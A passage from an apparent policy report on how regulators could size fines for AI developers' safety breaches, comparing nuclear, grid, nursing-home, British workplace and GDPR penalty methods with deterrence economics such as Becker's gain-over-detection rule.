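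The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had restarted the reactor on 18 May 2000 with heavy deposits of boric acid on the lid. The deposits pointed to a leak in the metal boundary that contains the coolant, and the plant's operating rules allowed no such leak. The company wrongly recorded that staff had cleaned and inspected the whole lid. It ran the plant until 16 February 2002.

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a penalty of $5.45 million, the largest in its history according to NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The accompanying letter, NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), breaks the sum into five parts:

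| Violation | Rating | Normal result | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with the leak | Red | No fine without actual consequences | $5,000,000 |
| False records of cleaning and inspection | Level I | $110,000 doubled to $220,000 | $110,000 |
| Not finding and correcting the cause of the deposits | Level II | $88,000 doubled to $176,000 | $110,000 |
| Not following the corrosion procedure | Level II | $88,000 doubled to $176,000 | $110,000 |
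| False answers to an NRC safety bulletin | Level I | $120,000 doubled to $240,000 | $120,000 |

The last four violations were wilful, so the officials used severity levels. They refused credit for finding or fixing the problems and doubled each base penalty, but the daily cap then reduced every figure to $110,000 for the earlier violations and $120,000 for the last. As a result, the formula gave the same $110,000 for Level I and Level II violations in 2000, although it was meant to separate them.

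The NRC would not normally have imposed a fine for running the reactor, because the lid never gave way. After consulting the agency's commissioners, its officials used their discretion to apply an exception for red findings. That decision accounts for about 92% of the total fine.

The NRC could have imposed a much larger penalty. The reactor ran for 640 days, counting both end dates, and at the daily maximums the penalty for the leak alone would have been about $75 million. The NRC weighed the danger, the company's many chances to notice the leak and the money it made by running the plant against two other considerations: the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal, and the agency's aim was deterrence, not punishment. These factors explain fairly well why the penalty was below $75 million, but not why it was $5 million rather than $15 million. Another operator could not have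 predicted either figure from the policy.

The company paid more for lying than for the danger itself. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution for false statements about the reactor, on top of the civil penalty it had already paid, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The company could not pass the $28 million on to its customers, EHS Today reported. According to an NRC fact sheet, the agency continued extra inspections through 2009, five years after it had cleared the plant to restart.

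### The electricity grid

A violation on the power grid can cause no harm for years and then contribute to a regional blackout. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards, backed by fines. The non-profit North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

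NERC's penalty table combines two scores. One is the violation risk factor, which measures how dangerous it is to break a requirement and which NERC assigns when it writes the requirement. Under NERC's *Violation Risk Factors*, a requirement is high-risk if breaking it could directly cause or contribute to instability, separation or cascading failures on the main grid. The other two risk levels are medium and lower.

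The violation severity level measures how far the company fell short, on a four-level scale. For a duty to test equipment, the level may depend on the share of devices the company failed to test. A company that skipped 4% of its tests gets a lower level than one that skipped 20%, whether or not any device would have failed.

The two scores lead to a range of dollars. These are the amounts in the table's original form:

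| Risk of the requirement | Lower severity | Moderate | High | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

Inflation adjustments have since raised the legal maximum above $1.5 million per violation per day. The grid's ranges are so wide that they only loosely constrain the starting penalty. A severe breach of a high-risk requirement can start at $20,000, while a slight breach of a medium-risk one can start at $30,000.

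Officials therefore need some other way to choose a figure, and the main one is an assessment of the individual case. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024), from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards with NERC, gives the usual formula:

risk = likelihood of occurrence × potential harm

Under this formula, a 1% chance of a $50 million blackout is as serious as a 50% chance of a $1 million one. The company makes the first estimate, in a risk assessment it must send with every violation it reports. The assessed risk affects both how officials resolve the case and any fine. Having the company assess the risk saves the regulator a lot of work but gives the company a reason to estimate low. Officials then adjust the fine for factors such as repeat violations, concealment, cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme.

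The best-known penalty came in January 2019, when NERC filed a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its security standards, none of which is known to have caused a blackout. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. NERC rated 52 of the violations as minimal risks, 62 as moderate and 13 as serious, but judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid.

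The settlement averages about $79,000 per violation, but that figure is of limited use because the two sides negotiated a single sum that can't be calculated from the table. The case does show a regulator treating many small lapses as evidence of one large weakness, which scoring each violation separately would miss. Most penalties are far smaller than this settlement. In January 2025, RTO Insider reported that FERC had upheld a $150,000 penalty for misrated facilities, meaning equipment whose stated safe power limit is wrong.

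NERC and its regional bodies can depart from the table if they explain why, and FERC can review the penalty. The governing statute requires only that a penalty bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

### Nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of America's nursing-home care, uses a grid that separates realised from potential harm more openly than the others do. State inspectors visit each home without warning, at least once every 15 months, and give every failing a letter:

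| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy | J | K | L |
| Actual harm, but no immediate jeopardy | G | H | I |
| No actual harm, with potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| No actual harm, with potential for minimal harm only | A | B | C |

The columns measure scope, or how many residents or staff the failing involves. The rows rise in severity from no harm to immediate jeopardy, which a home can reach without injuring anybody. Under the federal regulations, immediate jeopardy exists if a home's failing "has caused, or is likely to cause" serious injury, harm, impairment or death.

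In 2019 CMS told inspectors that, where no serious harm had occurred, they could find jeopardy only if such harm was likely, not merely possible. Without some such limit, almost any lapse in the care of frail people could count as jeopardy, because it could conceivably kill one of them.

The regulations group the rows into two bands of daily fines. The original amounts were $3,050 to $10,000 a day for immediate jeopardy and $50 to $3,000 a day for failings rated D to I. Failings rated A to C carry no fine. By 2024, inflation adjustments had raised the top of the upper band to more than $26,000 a day without changing the proportions.

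Suppose a home leaves the alarm on an outside door broken for ten days in January, so that several residents with dementia could have walked out into the cold, though none did. If inspectors find that death or serious injury was likely, the fine is at least 10 × $3,050 = $30,500. A second home drops a resident, bruising her, and takes ten days to correct how its staff lift people. Inspectors find actual harm but no jeopardy. Its daily fines can't total more than 10 × $3,000 = $30,000, so the regulations guarantee that it pays less than the first home, which hurt no one.

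Within each band, CMS officials use a calculator called the civil money penalty analytic tool. They enter the letter to get a base amount, and the tool adds to it for a bad record, repeated failings and culpability. They multiply a daily amount by the number of days and consider the home's finances. The tool matters most in the lower band, where the regulations allow the same daily fines for harmless failings as for harmful ones. In that band, actual harm raises the base amount from the figure for D to the higher figure for G.

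The tool is only guidance, so CMS can depart from its figure, but the fine must stay within the bands. If the home appeals and an administrative judge finds a basis for the fine, the judge can lower it, but not to zero, and must use the factors listed in the regulations.

### Workplaces in Great Britain

In the three American systems, a regulator proposes or imposes the fine. In Britain, the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, prosecutes the company and a criminal court sets the fine. The AI laws of California and New York are closer to the British system.

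The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies across Great Britain and allows unlimited fines. Since February 2016, courts in England and Wales have followed a Sentencing Council guideline, which doesn't bind Scottish courts. The guideline treats creating a risk as the offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove any injury.

The judge first decides how far the company was to blame. Very high culpability means a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law. High culpability means that the company fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring its own employees' warnings. Medium and low follow. The judge then combines the worst injury that the breach risked with the likelihood of that injury, to reach a harm category:

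| Likelihood of the injury | Death or lifelong dependence on care | Serious lasting injury | Lesser injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Medium | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Low | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 |

The category and the culpability give a starting fine, which also depends on the company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of at least £50 million, the starting fines are:

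| Culpability | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £500,000 |
| High | £2,400,000 | £1,100,000 | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1,300,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

Culpability affects the fine much more than it does at EPA, which adds at most 25% for it. In category 1, the starting fine for very high culpability is more than 13 times the starting fine for low culpability.

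A large company that ignores warnings about an unguarded machine can be fined before anyone has been near the blade. If the machine could kill and the likelihood is medium, the case falls into category 2. With high culpability, the starting fine is £1.1 million, within a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million.

If the machine kills a worker, the judge must consider either moving up to category 1, which more than doubles the starting fine to £2.4 million, or moving substantially up within the category 2 range. If the machine only cuts a worker's hand, the judge should not move up a category, because the first score already covers the risk of worse harm.

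The judge must consider the same increase when the breach exposed a number of people to the danger, even if it injured none of them. A company that endangers fifty workers without injuring any can therefore pay as large a fine as one whose breach kills the only worker it endangered.

National Grid Gas paid a £4 million fine in 2021 after it left hundreds of high-rise buildings out of the database it used to maintain gas pipes. The court sentenced the company for the risk to the residents, whose pipes had missed their inspections.

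Judges can move within the tables' wide ranges, go beyond them for a very large company, and cut the fine by up to a third for a guilty plea. Otherwise, they must follow the guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

### What the scores depend on

AI regulators have few past accidents to count and few, if any, inspectors inside the companies, so some parts of these penalty systems would be hard for them to run.

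The nuclear colours need the most data. To estimate a change in the chance of core damage, engineers use decades of records on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and a model of how those failures combine. The British likelihood score is rougher, but a judge can draw on long experience of injuries from unguarded machines and unsafe scaffolds. Without such a record, a finding of "medium likelihood" would depend mostly on which side had the more persuasive expert.

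A finding of immediate jeopardy depends on inspectors, who can try the door alarm, watch the staff and talk to the residents. Much of what they see would never appear in a document sent to a regulator. But inspectors on site can still miss a danger. The NRC had inspectors based at Davis-Besse, and the false records still helped the company keep a corroding reactor running. The NRC later wrote that it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known of the leak.

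To set NERC's severity level, an official needs only a written requirement and a count of how much of it the company carried out. Officials can also apply the NRC's factor for damage to oversight without any accident record, because they can establish that a statement was false before they know how dangerous the thing it concealed was. But both measure disobedience more reliably than danger. NERC makes up for this with its risk factor, which is based on engineers' knowledge of how grids collapse.

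| System | What it scores | Can a breach without harm reach the top band? | What realised harm adds | Who may depart from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NRC) | Actual and potential consequences, damage to oversight, wilfulness | Yes, Level I; but most power-reactor findings carry no fine without actual consequences | No fixed sum; it makes a fine possible for an ordinary reactor finding | The NRC, up to the daily cap |
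| Electricity (NERC) | Risk of the requirement and severity of the breach | Yes | No fixed sum; officials weigh it in the individual case | NERC and its regional bodies, with reasons; FERC on review |
| Nursing homes (CMS) | Severity and scope | Yes, if serious harm was likely | A higher row below immediate jeopardy, but in the same band of daily fines | CMS, within the bands; a judge on appeal, but not down to zero |
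| Workplaces (England and Wales) | Culpability, seriousness of the injury risked and its likelihood | Yes, category 1 | A higher category or a substantial rise within the range, unless the injury was milder than the one risked | The court, if following the guideline would be contrary to the interests of justice |

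## Making the breach unprofitable: deterrence theory and the size of a fine

Regulators of chemicals, reactors and workplaces start from how dangerous a violation was. Economists who study law enforcement ask instead what fine would have made the violation unprofitable for the company. On this view, a company can treat a $1 million fine for a breach worth $60 million as a business expense, even if an official scored the danger carefully.

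### The chance of punishment times the fine

The modern version of the theory comes from the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary choice. People commit it if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. For a company that weighs only average gains and losses, the rule takes four steps:

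1. The company gains g from the breach. If nobody detects it, the company keeps g.
2. With probability p, the regulator detects the breach and imposes a fine f, which leaves the company with g − f.
3. The average result is (1 − p) × g + p × (g − f), which simplifies to g − pf.
4. Complying yields zero, so the breach pays whenever g is larger than pf. The smallest fine that removes the profit is f = g/p.

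The hypothetical developer that ran its model for 30 days without a required safeguard gained $60 million and had a one-in-four chance of detection. The fine is $60 million ÷ 0.25 = $240 million. A company that did this four times would gain $240 million and get caught once on average, so the expected fine would equal its total gain.

If the regulator took back only the $60 million, the breach would cost the company $15 million on average, and the company would still expect to come out $45 million ahead. Many schedules add the economic benefit to the penalty once. That step alone removes the incentive only if detection is certain. Otherwise the rest of the penalty has to make up the difference.

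The simple rule also assumes that courts make no mistakes. In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show that wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence because they lower the expected fine for breaking the rule, and that wrongful fines also weaken it because companies can be fined even if they obey. If courts wrongly cleared 10% of the guilty companies that came before them and wrongly fined 10% of the innocent ones, compliance would reduce a company's expected fine by a fifth less than it would with no errors. The fine would have to rise from $240 million to $300 million to make up for this.

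### A fine set by the gain or by the harm

A fine of g/p, the company's gain divided by the probability of detection, is designed to stop the breach altogether. Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula instead divides the expected harm, h, by that probability, so f = h/p. A company facing this fine will still break the rule if it gains more than the harm it causes, and in their framework it should. If preventing $1 million of pollution damage would cost a factory $5 million, society is better off if the factory pollutes and pays the fine.

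The two formulas can give very different answers for the same breach. Suppose the missing safeguard could have contributed to a disaster costing $1 trillion:

| Chance of disaster during the month | Expected harm | Fine set by harm | Fine set by gain | Does the harm-based fine stop the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $40 million | $240 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $400 million | $240 million | Yes |

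An expert who picked the first probability would disagree with one who picked the second about whether the company should have complied. The gain-based fine is the same in both rows.

A harm-based fine is the better choice when officials can estimate the harm and some breaches are worth tolerating. It also doesn't require them to work out what each company gained. A gain-based fine makes more sense when lawmakers have decided that the conduct shouldn't happen, or when the gain is easier to measure than the danger. Economists have long argued over whether an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) doubts that society places any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime.

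Switching off an AI safeguard is a less clear case than arson, because users get some benefit from a faster service. But when a regulator can't estimate the likelihood of a disaster to within a factor of ten, a fine based on the company's gain is probably easier to defend than one based on expected harm.

Neither formula takes full account of the cost of enforcement. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats both as special cases of a more general rule that sets the punishment at the net cost of changing punishments enough to cause one more crime. This amount can be more or less than the damage the crime does.

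### Penalising the act or the damage

A regulator can impose either kind of fine when the company breaks the rule or only after an accident. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) compares ways of enforcing the law by the type of sanction, who brings the case and when the law intervenes.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state could charge the company $10 million after a rupture or $1 million for using the tank. Either charge would give the company the right incentive, provided it could pay.

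The strongest argument for penalising a risky act, rather than waiting for it to cause harm, is that people may not be able to pay the larger fine needed to deter them if the law waits. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, describes an act that benefits someone by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law waits for harm, a fine deters only someone who owns at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law penalises the act itself with certainty, the person needs to own only 50.

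The difference is large when the possible harm is an AI disaster. If the developer in the second row of the table has assets worth $100 billion and the law penalizes it only after a disaster, the most it can lose is $100 billion. A 1-in-10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $10 million. The company gains $60 million, so it goes ahead. It would need assets of more than $600 billion for the expected loss to exceed the gain. The company can afford a $400 million fine for the act itself, and at a one-in-four chance of detection the average cost of that fine is $100 million.

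The drawback of fining violations that cause no harm is that the regulator must know which acts are dangerous and how dangerous they are. Shavell's principle is that the less the state knows compared with the people it regulates, the later it should intervene. If officials can't tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they can at least observe the injuries. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, it should intervene earlier.

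AI developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which is a reason to wait for harm before penalising them, but the size of the possible damage is a reason to act earlier. The EPA largely avoids this conflict because its scientists evaluate a chemical before anyone calculates a fine. An AI regulator without such evaluations could still fine a company for the violation itself, based on what the company gained. It would need to know that the safeguard was important enough to require and how much the company gained by dropping it, but not how likely a disaster was.

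Act-based fines also cover only the conduct that officials can describe and check. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an inspector can easily see whether a factory has a pollution scrubber, but not so easily whether staff clean it properly. If the factory paid for all the pollution it caused, it would have a reason to install a scrubber and maintain it. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a developer's filter is switched on, but may find it harder to tell whether engineers keep it up to date. A developer that meets every requirement also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may release more models than it would if it bore the full cost.

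### Graver breaches have to cost more

A company that has decided to break a rule may still be able to choose which rule to break and how badly. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 "had just as well take $5,000". Marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the lesser violation, requires the expected penalty to rise with the seriousness of the offence.

A low cap removes this incentive because the graver breaches all receive the same maximum fine. The following table uses the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, a one-in-four chance of detection and hypothetical gains. It assumes that the court treats each lapse as one violation and applies Becker's rule up to the cap.

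| Breach | Gain | Fine that removes the profit | Fine under the cap | Average profit after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late risk summary | $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Skipped safety test | $2 million | $8 million | $1 million | $1.75 million |
| Month without a safeguard | $60 million | $240 million | $1 million | $59.75 million |

Under this cap, any breach worth more than $250,000 to the company is profitable on average. The company pays the same for skipping the test as for omitting the safeguard, so it has a financial reason to prefer the more lucrative breach, which in this case is also the more dangerous one.

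In practice the order could even reverse. Officials can easily spot a missing document, but not a filter that engineers have quietly switched off. If a court imposed the maximum for both, a late summary that officials were certain to notice would cost $1 million on average, and the hidden lapse would cost $250,000.

A very high flat fine has the same defect as a low one, as the thief's case shows. Polinsky and Shavell accept that, to keep the gap between penalties wide enough, the state may have to set the fine for the lesser act too low to deter it properly. They also show that when one inspection can uncover many kinds of breach, the best fines are low for minor harms, rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst. An audit of an AI developer would probably be this kind of inspection.

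### How EPA calculates the gain

Becker's rule needs a figure for g, and EPA has decades of practice in estimating one. Thurlow and Bushey (2014), in *Negotiating EPA Penalties*, describe the method from the viewpoint of lawyers who negotiate with the agency. EPA looks for three kinds of benefit:

- **Delayed costs.** A company that installs equipment two years late has had the use of the money in the meantime.
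- **Avoided costs.** A company that never ran the equipment has saved the wages, power and maintenance for good.
- **Competitive advantage.** A company may have made sales that it could not have made while complying.

For the first two, officials use a computer program called BEN, which accounts for taxes, inflation and interest. In a simplified example that leaves out tax and inflation, a factory waited two years to buy a required $10 million filter that costs $500,000 a year to run. At 8% interest, delaying the purchase was worth $10 million × (1.08² − 1), or about $1.66 million. The avoided running costs add $1 million, for a total of about $2.66 million.

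The value of the delay depends heavily on the interest rate. At 12.73%, the delay alone would be worth about $2.71 million. EPA used that rate against the steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum, and in 2004 a federal appeals court criticised the agency for going far beyond "leveling the economic playing field".

Competitive advantage is rarer and harder to prove. In *United States v. Union Township*, EPA agreed that Dean Dairy had saved nothing by putting off improvements to its wastewater system, which the delay had made more expensive. But the dairy had kept its milk production higher in the meantime, and an appeals court upheld more than $2 million in penalties for that benefit.

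The AI case looks more like the dairy than the factory. Running the safeguard for a month might have cost the developer only $2 million in staff and computing. If an official counted only that saving, Becker's rule would give a fine of $8 million, one-thirtieth of the $240 million, because nearly all the gain comes from offering a faster service.

EPA adds a gravity component to the benefit to reach what it calls the preliminary deterrence amount, rather than dividing the benefit by the chance of detection. Its general policy is not to settle for less than the benefit, though it makes exceptions when the benefit is trivial, when paying would bankrupt the company or when the agency might lose in court.

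Penalties for paperwork violations need a gravity component. Thurlow and Bushey cite an EPA official who observed that some violations, such as a missing label on a transformer containing toxic oil, save the company virtually nothing. A formula based only on gain would set the fine for a missing AI safety framework at little more than the cost of writing one. For breaches of reporting duties, officials therefore also need some measure of the damage to oversight, like those EPA and the NRC use.

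### More audits or higher fines

The $240 million figure depends on two guesses, the value of the month and the chance of detection. Both could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. The required fine, in millions of dollars, changes as follows:

| Chance of detection | Gain of $20 million | Gain of $60 million | Gain of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
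| 25% | 80 | 240 | 800 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| 90% | 22 | 67 | 222 |

Better detection reduces the required fine most when the chance of detection is low. For a $60 million gain, raising that chance from 5% to 10% cuts the required fine by $600 million, while raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the fine by about $53 million.

In Becker's model, the state can usually save money by raising the fine and catching fewer people, because investigators have to be paid while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, this reasoning leads, at its limit, to the largest fine the offender can pay and very little enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to stop well short of that, including marginal deterrence and the burden on people who dislike risk. Larger fines also do more harm when an innocent company is fined by mistake.

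Once the fine reaches its legal limit, the regulator can strengthen deterrence only by auditing more. The FRONTIER bill, with its daily count, would allow a fine of $30 million for a 30-day lapse. If the lapse was worth $20 million to the company, that fine is enough as long as the regulator detects at least two in three such lapses. If it was worth $60 million, more auditing won't help, because the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum for this developer, $600 million, is enough even for the $60 million lapse if the detection rate is at least 10%.

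Whether the extra audits are worth their cost depends on how much harm they prevent. Suppose a lapse causes expected harm of $100 million and gains the company $20 million, a net loss to society of $80 million. If an audit programme that raised detection from one in four to two in three cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one such lapse every eight years. These amounts are invented, but this is the right comparison for a regulator to make. The auditors would also find other breaches, so the programme's cost would be spread across more cases.

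How well a fine deters also depends on managers' attitude to risk. Becker shows that a given percentage increase in the chance of punishment deters people who like risk more than the same percentage increase in the fine, while the reverse is true for people who dislike risk. If AI executives are unusually willing to take risks, as some may be, a regulator should put more of its effort into detection than the simple rule implies.

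### Races between developers

Becker's company decides alone, but an AI developer may skip a precaution mainly because it fears that a rival will skip it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this situation, building on a 2020 model by Han and other colleagues.

In the model, pairs of companies race to develop a new AI capability, and the first to finish wins a prize. A company that skips safety work saves money and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out the prize. A regulator catches unsafe companies with some probability and slows them to a fraction of a safe company's speed. Because the penalty is lost time instead of money, nobody has to put a price on a month's lead. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they choose whether to skip safety work, and over many rounds they copy strategies that have worked for others.

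Without a regulator, and with a large prize, two thresholds determine what happens. Let s be the speed of an unsafe company relative to a safe one, and r the risk of disaster:

- The two companies together do better by being safe when r is greater than 1 − 1/s.
- They actually settle on safety only when r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from the fear of losing. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe company wins a quarter of the time: half the races against a safe rival, and none against an unsafe one. An unsafe company wins all its races against safe rivals and half of those against unsafe ones, or three-quarters in total. (The inequalities printed in the paper point the other way, apparently by mistake, since its text has companies choosing safety when the risk is high.)

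If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, the thresholds are 50% and about 83%. Bova and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where both companies would be better off if both were safe, but neither chooses to be. A regulator can move them to the safe outcome only if it catches unsafe companies often enough.

When the risk is below 50%, the same regulator does harm in the model, because it slows companies that would have served everyone better by moving fast. Bova and colleagues warn of over-regulation where the risk is low and the speed advantage is large. However, the 50% threshold counts only the companies' own payoffs. Counting the harm to victims as well would justify precautions at far lower risks, so the range of risks where regulation does more harm than good is probably much smaller than the threshold suggests. Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to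 outsiders would justify stronger incentives.

In the model, the regulator never penalises a safe company by mistake, but real regulators sometimes do. Polinsky and Shavell show how this slows careful companies as well. If officials measure precautions imperfectly, a company will often take more than the rule requires to reduce the risk of being wrongly penalised. A large fine for breaching a vague duty could therefore delay a developer that was already safe.

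Bova and colleagues also studied how governments should pay private regulators, who would play a role similar to the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER bill. A bounty for each unsafe company caught does not work, because once good regulators have deterred the companies, they have nobody left to catch and lose both their income and their reason to invest in better tests. A better approach is to pay them regularly and withhold the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government then needs enough expertise of its own to notice what they missed.

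### Unmeasurable gains, absent managers and hidden breaches

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows what a month's lead is worth, since it might win customers for years or a rival might catch up within weeks. The dairy's extra milk was much easier to count. One reply is that the estimate need not be exact, because a fine set too low leaves the breach profitable, while a company that obeys the rule pays nothing even if the fine is set too high. This is a good reply when the duty is clear, as with a named safeguard that is either on or off, but it is much weaker when an honest developer can't be sure whether it has complied.

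Another difficulty is that the people who decide to break the rule don't pay the fine. A manager might earn a large bonus for an early launch and leave before the regulator brings a case, and the shareholders would bear the $240 million. Polinsky and Shavell answer that a company facing the right fine has reason to supervise its staff and write their contracts to discourage violations. But they concede that a company can do little more to its employees than cut their pay or dismiss them, which may not be enough, and they see a place for personal criminal liability in such cases. Under the FRONTIER bill, individuals could go to prison, but only for wilfully disobeying an emergency order.

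High fines also give companies a reason to hide breaches, which is the most serious of the three problems because it undermines the formula itself. Suppose the developer could reduce its chance of detection from 25% to 10% by altering its records. With a fine of $240 million, that would lower the average cost of the breach from $60 million to $24 million, so concealment would be worth up to $36 million to the company. If the regulator responded by raising the fine for every breach to $600 million, concealment would be worth up to $90 million.

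A separate penalty for concealment works better. If the developer owed $240 million for the breach and another $360 million for falsifying the records, its average cost would be $60 million whether or not it hid the breach, so it would gain nothing by falsifying them.

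## Scaling the fine to the company: turnover, training cost and ability to pay

A fine of $240 million, enough to make the hypothetical developer's 30-day breach unprofitable, is a little over four days of that developer's turnover but twelve years of turnover for a laboratory that takes in $20 million a year. Regulators deal with this difference through two separate rules, one that raises the fine for a large company so that its managers take notice and one that lowers it for a company that can't pay. A company's size doesn't determine whether it can pay, since a huge company can be insolvent and a tiny one can have a billion dollars in the bank.

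Under Becker's simple rule, the fine depends only on what the company gained and how likely it was to get caught, so size alone is no reason to charge more. Size can still serve as a proxy for gain, because a large company usually gains more from the same breach, and officials can look up its turnover far more easily than they can work out its gain. Size can also be a proxy for danger. EPA's general penalty framework lists the size of the violator among the facts for judging actual or possible harm, along with the amount and toxicity of the pollutant. Fairness is another argument for scaling fines to size, because a sum that cripples a small company may barely punish a large one.

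### A share of the maximum, adjusted for turnover

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), caps fines in the same way as the AI Act. A company that breaches one of the less serious duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the more serious duties, the figures are €20 million or 4%. In both cases, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million.

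National regulators, coordinated by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), impose these fines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) give the regulators a common method. In one example, a social media company with a turnover of €200 million sold sensitive data about its users to data brokers.

1. **Maximum.** The company broke one of the graver duties. Because 4% of its turnover is only €8 million, the fixed maximum of €20 million applies.
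2. **Seriousness.** A breach of low seriousness starts at up to 10% of the maximum, a medium one at 10–20% and a high one at 20–100%. Officials rate this one high, which gives a range of €4 million to €20 million, and choose €10 million.
3. **Turnover.** For a company with a turnover between €100 million and €250 million, officials may keep only 15–50% of that sum. They keep 40%, or €4 million.
4. **Conduct.** Officials then weigh aggravating and mitigating factors. The example ends before this step, but in another one they add 30% for a sports club that had committed nearly the same breach two years earlier. That increase would bring the social media company's fine to €5.2 million.
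5. **Final check.** The fine must stay below €20 million. Officials also ask whether it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can move it again if it isn't.

The reductions in the third step look arbitrary, but they follow a pattern. These are the starting amounts for a breach that officials put at half the maximum, if they keep the largest share that each tier allows:

| Turnover | Half the maximum | Share kept | Starting amount | As a share of turnover |
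|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €10 million | 0.4% | €40,000 | 2% |
| €50 million | €10 million | 10% | €1 million | 2% |
| €250 million | €10 million | 50% | €5 million | 2% |
| €500 million | €10 million | 100% | €10 million | 2% |
| €2 billion | €40 million | No reduction | €40 million | 2% |

The law sets a fixed maximum fine for smaller companies, but the reductions turn it back into roughly a percentage of turnover. Officials don't have to apply the reductions, and they can set a lower fine within each tier.

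The seriousness rating takes potential harm into account. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hospital's faulty access controls left at least 20,000 patient files open to the wrong staff. The hospital could show that staff had used these permissions in at least 16 instances. Officials considered those instances, the 20,000 files and the 95,000 that the same weakness might have exposed, and rated the breach's seriousness as medium. Unlike EPA, the EDPB provides no grid for this rating and tells officials to judge the breach as a whole. It says it wants regulators to share a starting point and a method rather than arrive at identical fines.

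The European Commission has not published a method like this for the AI Act. If it borrowed the EDPB's bands, the hypothetical developer's maximum of $600 million would give a starting amount of up to $60 million for low seriousness, $60–120 million for medium and $120–600 million for high. The $240 million from Becker's rule falls in the high band. A medium rating would start at no more than half of that, and the company would probably still profit from the violation. EDPB officials can raise a fine because the company profited, but the examples don't calculate the profit. In one, the starting amount for a credit rating agency that illegally charged people to see their own data rises from €100,000 to €130,000, with no estimate of what the agency had collected.

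### Whose turnover, and from which year

The EDPB uses competition law's definition of a company, which covers the whole economic group. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, officials presume that the parent controls it, count the group's turnover and can hold the parent liable for the fine. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary acts independently. If an investor owns a smaller stake, officials have to prove that it could control the company and actually did.

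If the Commission reads the AI Act in the same way, the maximum fine will depend heavily on who owns the laboratory. An independent laboratory with a turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum of $600 million. If it belonged to a group with a turnover of $400 billion, the maximum would be $12 billion for the same model and the same missing safeguard. If a technology company held 30% of the laboratory and supplied its computing, that company's turnover would normally not be counted.

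Officials use turnover from the financial year before the decision to fine, not the year of the breach, so a slower decision raises the maximum fine for a growing company. If a developer had a turnover of $5 billion when it switched off the safeguard and $20 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine would rise from $150 million to $600 million while the case was going on.

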